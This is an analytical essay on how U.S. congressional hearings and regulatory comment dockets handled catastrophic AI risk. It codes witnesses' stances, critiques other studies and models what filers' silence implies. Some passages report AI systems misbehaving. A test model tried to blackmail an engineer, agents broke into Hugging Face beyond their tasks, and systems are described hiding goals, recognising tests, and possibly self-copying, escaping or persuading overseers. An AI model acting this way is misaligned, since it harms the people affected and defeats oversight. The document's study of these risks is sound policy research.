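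Members sometimes assume in their questions that the danger is real, and a witness who answers without objecting doesn't necessarily agree. A member may also raise the subject just as time runs out, leaving the witness no chance to reply. The coder should note both cases.

Researchers also need to separate testimony from the papers that a committee prints with it. The record of the May 2023 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), is about 1,480 pages, and more than 1,200 of them are a single report from an outside group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Anyone who used a language model to code the whole file would mostly be coding that report.

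Official records can take more than a year to appear, so researchers often have to rely on transcripts from news sites, which contain errors. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of a later hearing, a witness warns that nobody knows how to make "a GI systems" safe, a sentence that a search for "AGI" would miss.

### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach looked for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses often expressed and senators adopted. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then coded passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes.

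Leach found three beliefs about AI. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet help cure cancer or address climate change, but Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses". The second is that AI is inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is that American AI companies serve the country's values and interests. For example, Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, warned against copying China's approach to regulation.

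According to Leach, these beliefs made strong regulation look unworkable or even un-American, and the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". The industry's share is unclear. Leach writes that 21 people testified, and the appendix lists 21 names, but Leach also writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". Eight of the 21 (38%) have "tech industry" as their only label. Adding those who have a second label as well, such as Bengio, makes 11, and adding two former insiders makes 13 (62%), though both insiders criticised AI companies and so hardly spoke for the industry. The industry was the largest group on each of these counts, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong a word for 38%.

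The study can't show how often witnesses disputed catastrophic risk, because Leach didn't count statements of any kind. Leach also doesn't report using a second coder, and is openly critical, predicting that the technology "will never live up to" the hype.

Some of Leach's quotations look different in context. Leach quotes Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion as an example of the belief in great benefits, but Russell immediately followed it with Alan Turing's warning that people should expect machines to take control. Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI development or limit the companies' power. But Altman told the subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences, and Blumenthal also proposed a licensing system.

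### Fifteen witnesses

The table below covers fifteen witnesses from six hearings. It leaves out the subcommittee's hearings on journalism and election deepfakes because catastrophic risk was outside their topics.

| Hearing | Witness | Position on catastrophic risk | Who raised it | In the witness's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 2023 | Altman (OpenAI) | Accepts | Blumenthal, then Marcus | "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" |
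| | Marcus (New York University) | Borderline acceptance | Marcus | "there are more genies yet to come" |
| | Montgomery (IBM) | Does not address it | Senator Kennedy | "These systems are within our control today" |
| Senate, July 2023 | Amodei (Anthropic) | Accepts | Amodei | "might threaten humanity as they become truly autonomous" |
| | Bengio (Mila) | Accepts | Bengio | "loss of control of superhuman AIs" |
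| | Russell (Berkeley) | Accepts | Russell | "how do we maintain power, forever, over entities more powerful than ourselves?" |
| Senate, September 2023 | Dally (NVIDIA) | Disputes: unreal, grade 2 | Dally | "science fiction, not reality" |
| | Smith (Microsoft) | Borderline acceptance | Smith | "Let's keep AI under the control of people" |
| | Hartzog (Boston University) | Does not address it | – | "resist the idea that AI is inevitable" |
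| Senate, September 2024 | Toner (Georgetown University) | Accepts | Toner | "literal human extinction" |
| | Saunders (formerly OpenAI) | Accepts | Saunders | "AGI could also cause catastrophic harm" |
| House, 2025 | Clark (Anthropic) | Accepts | Clark, then members | "We have to get safety right" |
| | Beall (policy advocate) | Accepts | Beall | "humanity against time" |
| | Mahnken (defence analyst) | Does not address it | Representative Dunn | – |
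| Senate, September 2026 | Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | Accepts | Kokotajlo | "This is a recipe for disaster" |

Of the fifteen witnesses in the table, nine clearly accept the risk and one disputes it. The table omits two other witnesses from September 2024 and all four from a Senate hearing in May 2025. At least one witness therefore disputed the risk, and the total would be seven if all six omitted witnesses did too.

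### Altman's worst fear

On May 16, 2023, Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind and asked what his biggest nightmare was, and Altman answered by talking about jobs.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising current AI, then told the senators that he didn't think Altman's worst fear was about employment, and that Altman had never said what it was. When Blumenthal pressed him, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He didn't mention extinction, but he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk two weeks later.

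A coder might hesitate to record Altman as accepting catastrophic risk based on that exchange alone, but his later answers were more specific. He wanted safety tests to check whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild", and he suggested requiring licences for models that could help create new biological agents. He gave both answers in response to senators, so a study of only opening statements would miss them.

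Senator John Kennedy asked the most direct question about mass death. He told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, and asked for two or three reforms. Christina Montgomery of IBM proposed transparency and rules for the riskiest uses. Because Kennedy had told her to assume the danger, the fact that she didn't dispute it isn't evidence of what she believed. According to Roll Call, she dismissed existential risk at a Senate briefing.

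Marcus's testimony is hard to code. He said artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away, which sounds like a direct dispute of the "distant" kind, but he was talking about when the technology would transform work. He also warned of "more genies yet to come", such as machines that improve themselves. He wanted research on long-term safety but never described a catastrophe.

### Three witnesses who agreed

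Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) lists Amodei, Bengio and Russell as the witnesses on July 25, 2023. All three acknowledged catastrophic risk in their opening remarks. Blumenthal mentioned extinction before they spoke, but he had already read their written testimony, so the witnesses had raised the subject first, in writing. According to the law firm Crowell's *The Future is Here* (2023), Blumenthal told the hearing that "the future is not science fiction or fantasy".

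Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. He said that some steps in making one require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI tools of 2023 could supply part of it. He extrapolated from their progress and saw a substantial risk that AI would supply the rest within two to three years.

Bengio said that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely. A 10% risk, for example, would fall to 0.1%, but he gave no starting figure in that answer. He also warned that some people would ignore the rules.

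Russell described the problem of badly specified goals and added that with language models, nobody even knows what the goals are. He described the problem of badly specified goals again at the Insight Forum.

### "Science fiction, not reality"

The one clear dispute in the table came on September 12, 2023. In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), Dally acknowledged, unprompted, that some people feared AI would escape human control, but said that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality".

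His reasoning, including his answer to a follow-up question, goes roughly like this:

1. An AI model is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output.
2. The output can't cause harm unless someone connects it to something harmful.
3. Wherever serious harm is possible, people can put a human between the output and the harm.
4. People will therefore always decide how much power AI has.

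The third step of the argument shows only that people can keep control, not that they will, as the conclusion requires. Four months earlier, Marcus had told the same subcommittee that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, free software that lets a language model use the internet and write code with little supervision. People were already giving up human oversight because it was convenient.

A human in the loop also has to resist persuasion, because the safeguard is weak if a model can persuade its supervisor to approve a harmful action. In May, Altman had suggested that the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour should be one of the thresholds for a licence.

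Dally could reply that he had only promised control "as long as we're, you know, careful". On that reading, he and the worried witnesses disagree mainly about how careful people will be. His argument resembles the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument that Swoboda and colleagues analysed. Dally's argument counts as a direct dispute because he expected AI to stay under control and called the alternative fiction. It gets grade 2 because he gave a reason, and it comes close to grade 3 because he explained how people could stop an AI's output from causing harm.

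Blumenthal followed up by remarking that "science fiction has a way of coming true." He asked how to counter the public's fear and stop it from becoming reality, but didn't ask Dally for evidence.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also mentioned science fiction, but he was arguing for safety brakes on AI that controls power grids or water supplies, so that the threats people worry about "remain part of science fiction and don't become a new reality". Blumenthal used the phrase in several hearings to say that the danger was real. A search for "science fiction" would therefore find remarks by all three men, though only Dally was disputing the danger.

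Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, said nothing about catastrophe in his opening statement. He called transparency, bias reduction and ethical principles "half measures" and urged lawmakers to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all. He also rejected the idea that AI is inevitable, an objection Leach doesn't discuss.

### Former insiders in 2024

For its September 17, 2024 hearing, the subcommittee invited people who had worked for or overseen AI companies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that many people inside the companies believed AI as smart as humans or smarter could at worst lead to extinction. She was reporting other people's beliefs, but she added that she didn't know how hard such systems would be to control and that waiting to see was "not an option". Together, these statements justify coding her as accepting that the risk is real.

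Toner also criticised the companies' frequent argument that it is too early for rules because the science of AI safety is immature. In her view, companies that say this are in effect admitting that they don't know how to prevent massive harm, while asking the public to trust them even though they are under intense pressure to move fast. Her proposals were modest and included transparency, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers.

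William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, thought it plausible that a company could build artificial general intelligence within three years. He told the senators that OpenAI's newest system could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. This partly supports the forecast Amodei had made fourteen months earlier, though helping experts with a known threat is much less than enabling amateurs to carry out a large attack.

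### Two hearings about winning, 2025

The Senate Commerce Committee titled its May 8, 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race". The Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar lists the witnesses as Altman, Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, described a choice between American "entrepreneurial freedom" and Europe's "command and control policies", according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*.

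Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) reports that all four executives urged a hands-off approach to AI, and calls this a notable shift for some of them. Fortune (2025) contrasts their position with Altman's call two years earlier for a licensing agency. Smith had also supported licences for advanced models in 2023.

This doesn't show that either man had come to think catastrophe less likely, since the committee, the administration and the subject had all changed. Klobuchar brought up the uncertainty herself, quoting a columnist who thought nobody could know whether AI was leading to "heaven or hell".

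A House hearing that year had a similar subtitle, "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", but discussed loss of control in more depth. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the commentator thezvi, describes the hearing in detail from the video. Thezvi thinks nobody should build human-level AI without knowing how to make it safe, and judges the witnesses by that standard.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said that winning the race was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement". He mentioned weapons risks and a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Mark Beall distinguished an ordinary race with China from a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He later said that the line China must not cross was AI that does its own AI research.

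Members of Congress raised much of the rest. Raja Krishnamoorthi played a film clip that he presented as showing a rogue AI army. Neal Dunn asked Clark about the blackmail test and about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers them. After Clark talked about safety testing, Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better". Jill Tokuda brought up superintelligence at the end of her time, too late for an answer.

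Dunn asked Thomas Mahnken what mistakes Congress might make in a world with human-level AI. Mahnken named weak export controls and overregulation. Someone worried about extinction could have listed very different mistakes, but Mahnken didn't say whether he thought that danger was real.

When asked whether some outside checks should be mandatory, Clark said it was too early to decide and that the country first needed tests everyone could agree on. Amodei, who worked for the same company, had told the Senate in July 2023 that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release. Both men took catastrophic risk seriously, but Clark was more cautious about making tests mandatory.

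### Kokotajlo's testimony in September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, witnesses could point to a real incident. During an internal OpenAI test, AI agents had reached the open internet and broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On September 30, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed it before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, published his opening statement, which argues roughly as follows:

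1. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate AI research, and he puts the chance of success by the end of 2028 at about 50%.
2. Today's AI systems sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, and sometimes hide it.
3. People are getting worse at noticing, because the systems increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at hacking.
4. Automated research would therefore put possibly untrustworthy systems in charge of designing their successors.

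The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for the second step. According to Kokotajlo, about a thousand agents took part, and they knew the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. They had also scored reasonably well on tests of whether their goals matched what people wanted. The incident counts against Dally's assumption that people would keep humans between AI and serious harm. It doesn't show that a more capable system would cause a catastrophe, or that developers couldn't catch it. Kokotajlo fears that developers "may not notice until it is too late".

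He proposed more transparency and a cut in the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, for example from around half to 10%. The cut would slow research automation and free computing power for safety work and customers.

A viewer's comment under his post also mentions Paul Ohm and Chris Painter as speakers. The comment isn't an official witness list, so it doesn't establish whether the subcommittee invited a sceptic.

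### How invitations and questions affect the count

With so few witnesses, the committees' choice of whom to invite greatly affects the results. If the subcommittee had replaced one of its three witnesses in July 2023 with someone who shared Dally's view, the share of disputes in the table would have risen from 7% to 13%.

The subcommittee's members could also largely predict what that panel would say, since Amodei and Bengio had signed the extinction statement two months earlier. In 2024, the subcommittee chose former insiders, and Hawley said the hearing would begin to test company executives' promises. Cruz's committee then heard only from executives. Party control doesn't fully explain the choice of witnesses, because Cruz and Hawley are both Republicans and Hawley's subcommittee heard from Kokotajlo.

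As with the dockets, following witnesses who appear more than once, such as Altman and Smith, would give a fairer comparison, but it would still have to account for how members' questions shaped the testimony. Blumenthal steered Altman towards jobs, and Kennedy's question assumed the danger. In the House, members' questions raised much about loss of control that the opening statements had left out.

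Committees could make the record much more useful by asking every witness whether AI might cause mass death or human extinction, how likely that is, and why. Schumer asked a similar question about p(doom), but in private.

### A city council asks about the worst case

On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on ten bills to regulate AI in the city. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, came voluntarily.

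The three former researchers accepted the danger. Coxon thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" and said this could end in extinction (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Kokotajlo repeated parts of his Senate testimony almost word for word, including a warning that safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later". A count that included both hearings would therefore record the same argument twice.

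OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent policy staff. Stan (2026) reports in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* that they "could not put a number on the worst-case risk". Someone can take a danger seriously without being able to calculate it, so this doesn't directly dispute the risk. Stan's summary could describe either "we don't know", which would leave the question open, or "it is too small to measure", which would dispute the risk.

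SpaceXAI sent nobody to the hearing despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court. The company's absence shouldn't count as silence about catastrophic risk, because its representatives never heard the question.

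## Filers' evidence and incentives, and what silence about risk shows

A senator can ask a witness about extinction, but nobody questions those who file written comments. When a comment doesn't mention that risk, readers have to infer why from the evidence the filer chose, what the filer stood to gain from different arguments, and what the filer said elsewhere.

### What filers cite

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence in the 2,664 comments they kept from 40 dockets. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to extract each citation along with the sentence it supported. On comments the researchers had labelled by hand, the model found about 90% of the citing sentences, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. Of the 26,540 citations in the final data, 54% are to websites, including news articles and company blogs, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents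 and 6% to legal sources.

Businesses cited relatively little, with about four citations in a business comment of typical length. At equal length, university comments had 2.4 times as many citations as business comments, civil society comments 2.3 times and trade association comments 1.7 times. Individuals' comments had about 40% fewer than business comments. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate.

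Preprints, papers posted online before peer review, made up 41.9% of the cited research. After adjusting for length and for differences between organisations, Tran and colleagues found no type of filer that relied on preprints significantly more than the others. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and that number will probably rise because the newest ones have had little time to go through review. Anyone writing about the latest AI models has few other sources, so citing a preprint isn't in itself a sign of weak evidence.

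Tran and colleagues did not record filers' positions or why they cited a source. The Center for Data Innovation, for example, cast doubt on sudden jumps in what AI can do by citing a paper on emergent abilities. A filer who cited the same paper to attack it would look identical in the data. The study therefore can't show whether people who disputed catastrophic risk had better or worse evidence than people who feared it. One of the statistical models also covers 26 dockets instead of 40, and the difference is unexplained.

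The extracted sentences would still be a good starting point for further work. A coder could select those that cite research on weapons or loss of control and record whether the filer used the research to support or dispute claims of danger.

Tran and colleagues think that businesses' light use of citations conflicts with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". This is a little unfair, because a start-up that reports its legal bills has supplied first-hand evidence without citing anything. But no company's accounts can show that a future model will be safe, so a careful rebuttal of concerns about catastrophic risk would have to draw on research. Businesses cited research articles 83% less often than websites, which is consistent with the scarcity of careful rebuttals in the 2024 and 2025 filings, but equally consistent with most businesses having written about something else.

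Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate businesses did, and government documents at 2.3 times. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave legal and government evidence to the associations that represent them. A company might also leave rebuttals about risk to its association, so a researcher would need to read both filings before concluding that the company had nothing to say.

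### What agencies respond to

Filers have reason to choose arguments that officials are likely to act on. Most research on this subject covers binding rules, because researchers can compare the proposed rule with the final one.

In their review of research on public comments, Tran and colleagues explain that early studies found little evidence of disproportionate business influence. But later studies by Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced filers, particularly businesses, have more influence than others. Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who said they valued data and technical recommendations.

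It is hard to tell whether comments cause the changes that follow them. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) broke proposed EPA rules into 12,243 obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and used language models to match comments to them. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But among obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Contentious rules may both attract more comments and need more rewriting. Most of the revised obligations had received no comments.

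The type of argument seems to matter more than the number of people who make it. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro examined 708 issues that commenters raised about 12 major federal rules. The table shows how often the agencies agreed with different types of comment.

| Kind of comment | Agency agreed |
|---|---|
| Request to clarify the wording | 54% |
| Request for a substantive change | 38% |
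| Economic argument | 29% |
| Legal argument | 14% |

The categories overlap, since an economic argument can also ask for a substantive change. Agencies were no more likely to agree when several commenters raised the same issue, which is hard to reconcile with Yackee's finding about numbers. Shapiro also found that agencies gave legal arguments the longest replies, even though they agreed with those arguments least often. The replies were probably long because officials expected a judge to read them.

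A comment's quality may also matter more than its sender's power. Kinnard (2026) studied comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission between 2010 and 2022. The agency's final rules were no more likely to cite comments from committee chairs and members of the majority party than those from other members, but they were more likely to cite better comments. Love found that about two-thirds of such citations came with no change to the binding text, so Kinnard's result may show which comments officials noticed rather than which ones persuaded them.

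None of these studies has a category for comments arguing that a hazard doesn't exist, so there is no success rate to compare with the 29% for economic arguments. The findings may also not apply to requests for information, where there is no proposed rule to revise. *Lost in Translation* concludes that officials in the United States, Australia and Colombia were largely unresponsive to comments on AI. Its American case was the 2024 open-weights docket. NTIA, however, said the comments on that docket had helped shape its findings.

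### Why a lawyer might leave out a good rebuttal

A lawyer whose client opposes a licensing rule for advanced AI might also have a good argument that the feared catastrophe won't happen.

The cost argument is easier to make because the client knows how many people it would have to hire to comply, and officials can accept the figures without changing their views about the danger. A good argument about legal authority could defeat the rule entirely, because the size of the danger doesn't matter if the agency has no power to issue licences.

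The rebuttal is much harder for the officials to evaluate, because they would have to judge a disputed forecast about technology that doesn't exist yet, probably while well-known scientists told them the opposite. The rebuttal would also make catastrophe the main subject of the discussion, which the client may not want. And if one of the client's models later caused serious harm, people suing the company could quote its assurance that no such thing would happen. A sensible lawyer might therefore leave the rebuttal out, especially with a 15-page limit.

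When a binding rule is at stake, filers have a legal reason to raise every serious objection. But in a 2015 statement in the Federal Register, the Administrative Conference invited courts to consider, before refusing to hear an objection, whether another participant had raised it. A company might therefore leave an objection to someone else, even in a rulemaking.

Lawyers may also think about the courts less than this suggests. Libgober and Rashin, whose work Fan and Yao summarise, read comments on high-stakes financial rules and found that most only supplied information and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. But a filer can preserve an objection for a later lawsuit without threatening one, so these filers may still have had lawsuits in mind.

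The lawyer would badly need the rebuttal in one situation, when a rule's expected benefit far exceeds its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule would cost $200 million a year and remove a yearly risk of one in 1,000 of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected benefit is $1 billion a year, five times the cost. Unless the cost estimate is far too low, complaining about the $200 million won't defeat the rule. The lawyer would have to persuade officials that the disaster would be much less harmful, that the rule wouldn't prevent it, or that its yearly probability is below one in 5,000, the break-even point.

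Silence would therefore reveal more in a rulemaking where the agency had published such a calculation. The large federal consultations on advanced AI were requests for information, so filers had no official estimate of the danger to dispute. Levin's account of *Ohio v. EPA* shows how much can depend on this kind of calculation. The objection the EPA left unanswered was that its pollution plan might no longer be cost-effective, because it would cover only about half of the original 23 states.

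### Five explanations for silence

The table lists five reasons why a filer who opposes regulation might never mention catastrophic risk, and how a filer with each reason would probably respond if asked about it directly.

| Reason for silence | Likely answer to a direct question |
|---|---|
| The filer agrees that the danger is real | Accepts the danger, but may still oppose the rule |
| The filer doubts the danger but has no good rebuttal | Changes the subject, or dismisses the danger without a reason |
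| The notice asked about something else | States a view, with whatever reasons the filer has |
| The filer is cautious because its leaders have warned of extinction | Accepts the danger in careful words, or avoids giving a number |
| The filer thinks the claim is too weak to need an answer | Dismisses the danger, and gives reasons if pressed |

Only one of the five explanations for silence is a lack of good arguments, and several can be true at once. For example, a company might agree with part of the warning, think the rest is silly, and not have been asked about either part.

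The notice's wording is probably the most common reason for silence about risk in the Action Plan docket, since filers could answer the notice completely without forming any view about extinction.

The companies that build the most advanced models have the most reason to be cautious in what they say about risk. Denying the danger would contradict their own leaders, while emphasising it would invite rules on their products. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at the company, later put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Yet Anthropic's 2025 filing gave loss of control only half a sentence, so a company can barely mention a danger in a docket even when some of its own people are very worried about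 it.

Some opponents of AI regulation may not mention extinction because they think the claim is too absurd to need an answer, just as a biologist commenting on farm policy wouldn't refute astrology. This reason for silence is the hardest to detect because nothing in the filing shows it. It has become less plausible as more officials take the danger seriously, because a filer who considers the claim absurd still takes a risk by leaving it unanswered if the officials reading the comment believe it.

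A filer may also have made the argument in private. *Lost in Translation* notes that the people who answer consultations tend to be policy insiders who already have a voice in the capital. A company that can explain its doubts to officials privately doesn't need to put them in a public filing. Such conversations would make the docket a poor guide to what officials heard, and outsiders can't count them.

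### How much silence should change an estimate

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability using new evidence. Here it gives the probability that a filer who said nothing about the danger has a good rebuttal. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose 1,000 filers oppose a rule, and half of them have a good rebuttal on catastrophic risk. In an ordinary docket, 80% of those with a rebuttal stay silent about the risk because they prefer to argue about costs. Of those without one, 95% stay silent and the other 5% mention the risk, perhaps to make a poor argument or to agree that it exists.

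Now suppose someone asks the same filers directly whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and 20% of those with a good rebuttal stay silent, compared with 80% of those without one.

| | Have a good rebuttal | Have none | Chance that a silent filer has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filers | 500 | 500 | – |
| Silent in a docket | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| Silent when asked directly | 100 | 400 | 20% |

Of the 875 filers in the docket who are silent about risk, 400 (46%) have a good rebuttal. Before reading a filer's comment, a reader would put the chance of a good rebuttal at 50%, so silence barely changes it. When someone asks the filers directly, 500 stay silent and only 100 of them have a good rebuttal, so silence then lowers the chance to 20%.

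The strength of silence as evidence depends on how much more likely it is from a filer without a good rebuttal than from a filer with one. In the docket, those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.80, a ratio of about 1.2. When filers are asked directly, they are 0.80 and 0.20, a ratio of 4. If filers with a good rebuttal used it half the time in dockets, 250 of them would stay silent instead of 400, and the chance that a silent filer had one would fall to 34%. Nobody has measured how often filers with a good rebuttal use it.

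Silence from many filers is weaker evidence if they share a reason for it. Suppose that ten AI companies either all know of a good rebuttal or all lack one, at even odds, and that each has an 80% chance of staying silent in a docket if it knows of one and a 95% chance if it doesn't. If all ten are silent and each decided independently, the chance that they know of a rebuttal falls from 50% to about 15%, because (0.80 / 0.95)^10 is about 0.18, and 0.18 / 1.18 is about 0.15. But the companies all read the same notice, and some may use the same law firm or belong to the same trade association. If one shared reason kept all ten quiet, the chance stays close to 46%, the figure for one silent company, because the other nine add almost no evidence.

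Even silence in response to a direct question can have a simple explanation. Balasubramaniyan, who ignored the subject of the Senate's 2023 forum, runs a company that detects deepfakes. He would probably have written about deepfakes whether or not he had a good rebuttal, so the 20% in the table is too low for him.

### The same organisation in different venues

The best way to choose between the explanations is to compare what one organisation wrote in a docket with what it said when catastrophe was the subject. Ideally, both statements should date from around the same time and come from people authorised to speak for the organisation.

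People also have incentives when they speak publicly, so their statements aren't a perfect measure of what they believe. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's comments as either a blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A company may benefit from expressing more worry to the public than to a regulator.

#### OpenAI

In 2023, Altman signed the extinction statement, and Mądry acknowledged catastrophic risk in OpenAI's statement to the Senate forum. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that people's access to advanced AI needed protection from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". It mentioned weapons and cyberattacks only in a proposal that the government share tools and classified intelligence with AI companies. That October, OpenAI told the government about data centres and more than $400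 billion of investment over three years. It also wanted advanced AI to protect national security, partly by having federal agencies use it.

Nothing in these filings suggests that OpenAI had changed its mind about the danger. The more likely explanations for its silence are that it still accepted the danger, that the government had asked about something else, and that it was being cautious. A company that accepts a danger has little use for a rebuttal, so it hardly matters whether OpenAI had a good one. The documents also had different authors. Chris Lehane, the company's vice president for global affairs, signed the March filing, and a policy executive would probably write more about policy than about how AI might escape control.

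A much starker statement came in 2026 from Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board and safety committee that year. According to Axios, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. He was giving his own view about eighteen months after the March filing, so it isn't evidence of what the company believed in 2025. But it makes it even harder to believe that OpenAI secretly thinks the danger isn't real.

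#### Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in light regulation. In a December 2025 filing on science policy, the firm described itself as a leading investor in start-ups and open-source AI developers.

In their summary of the firm's Action Plan filing, Ramaswamy and colleagues mentioned risk only as "speculative fear". Agreement that the danger is real can't be the main reason they said so little, at least about extinction, because Casado had disputed that danger at the Senate forum in 2023. The wording of the notice is a more likely reason.

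The firm's other filings help to explain its choice of arguments. In a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), on competition law and how companies may work together, the firm argued that legal uncertainty falls hardest on start-ups because they lack the resources of large companies. Its argument about AI rules is similar. Extinction risk wasn't at issue in the competition filing, so the firm wasn't using the argument there to avoid debating it. The firm seems to make this argument whatever the subject, so finding it in an AI docket is poor evidence that the firm had no rebuttal to claims about extinction.

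Casado had a direct invitation to discuss catastrophe, but he gave it one paragraph in his statement and didn't explain where any particular scenario fails. He may have thought the burden of proof was on the other side. Still, his short answer is better evidence that the firm had no careful rebuttal ready in 2023 than its brief remark in the Action Plan docket is.

#### Meta

Meta may have left out a rebuttal its own staff could have supplied. While he was the company's chief AI scientist, LeCun disputed the danger on the Lex Fridman podcast, and his reply about manipulative AI was specific enough for grade 3.

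Meta doesn't dispute the danger in any of the coded passages from its filings. Its arguments about marginal risk and China both served its business of releasing open models, and officials could accept either one without agreeing with LeCun about the future of AI.

LeCun was speaking for himself, and his most specific reply covered only one threat, so Meta may not have had a complete rebuttal. His arguments may also be wrong. But the comparison shows that a company can employ a prominent scientist who publicly disputes the danger and still rely on other arguments in a docket.

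One company can't show how often this happens, but a larger study could. Researchers could list organisations whose senior staff had published reasoned arguments disputing catastrophic risk, then count how many left those arguments out of their filings. If 40 out of 50 did, that would support the invented figure of 80% for silence in a docket. If only 10 did, silence would be much stronger evidence that a filer had no good rebuttal.
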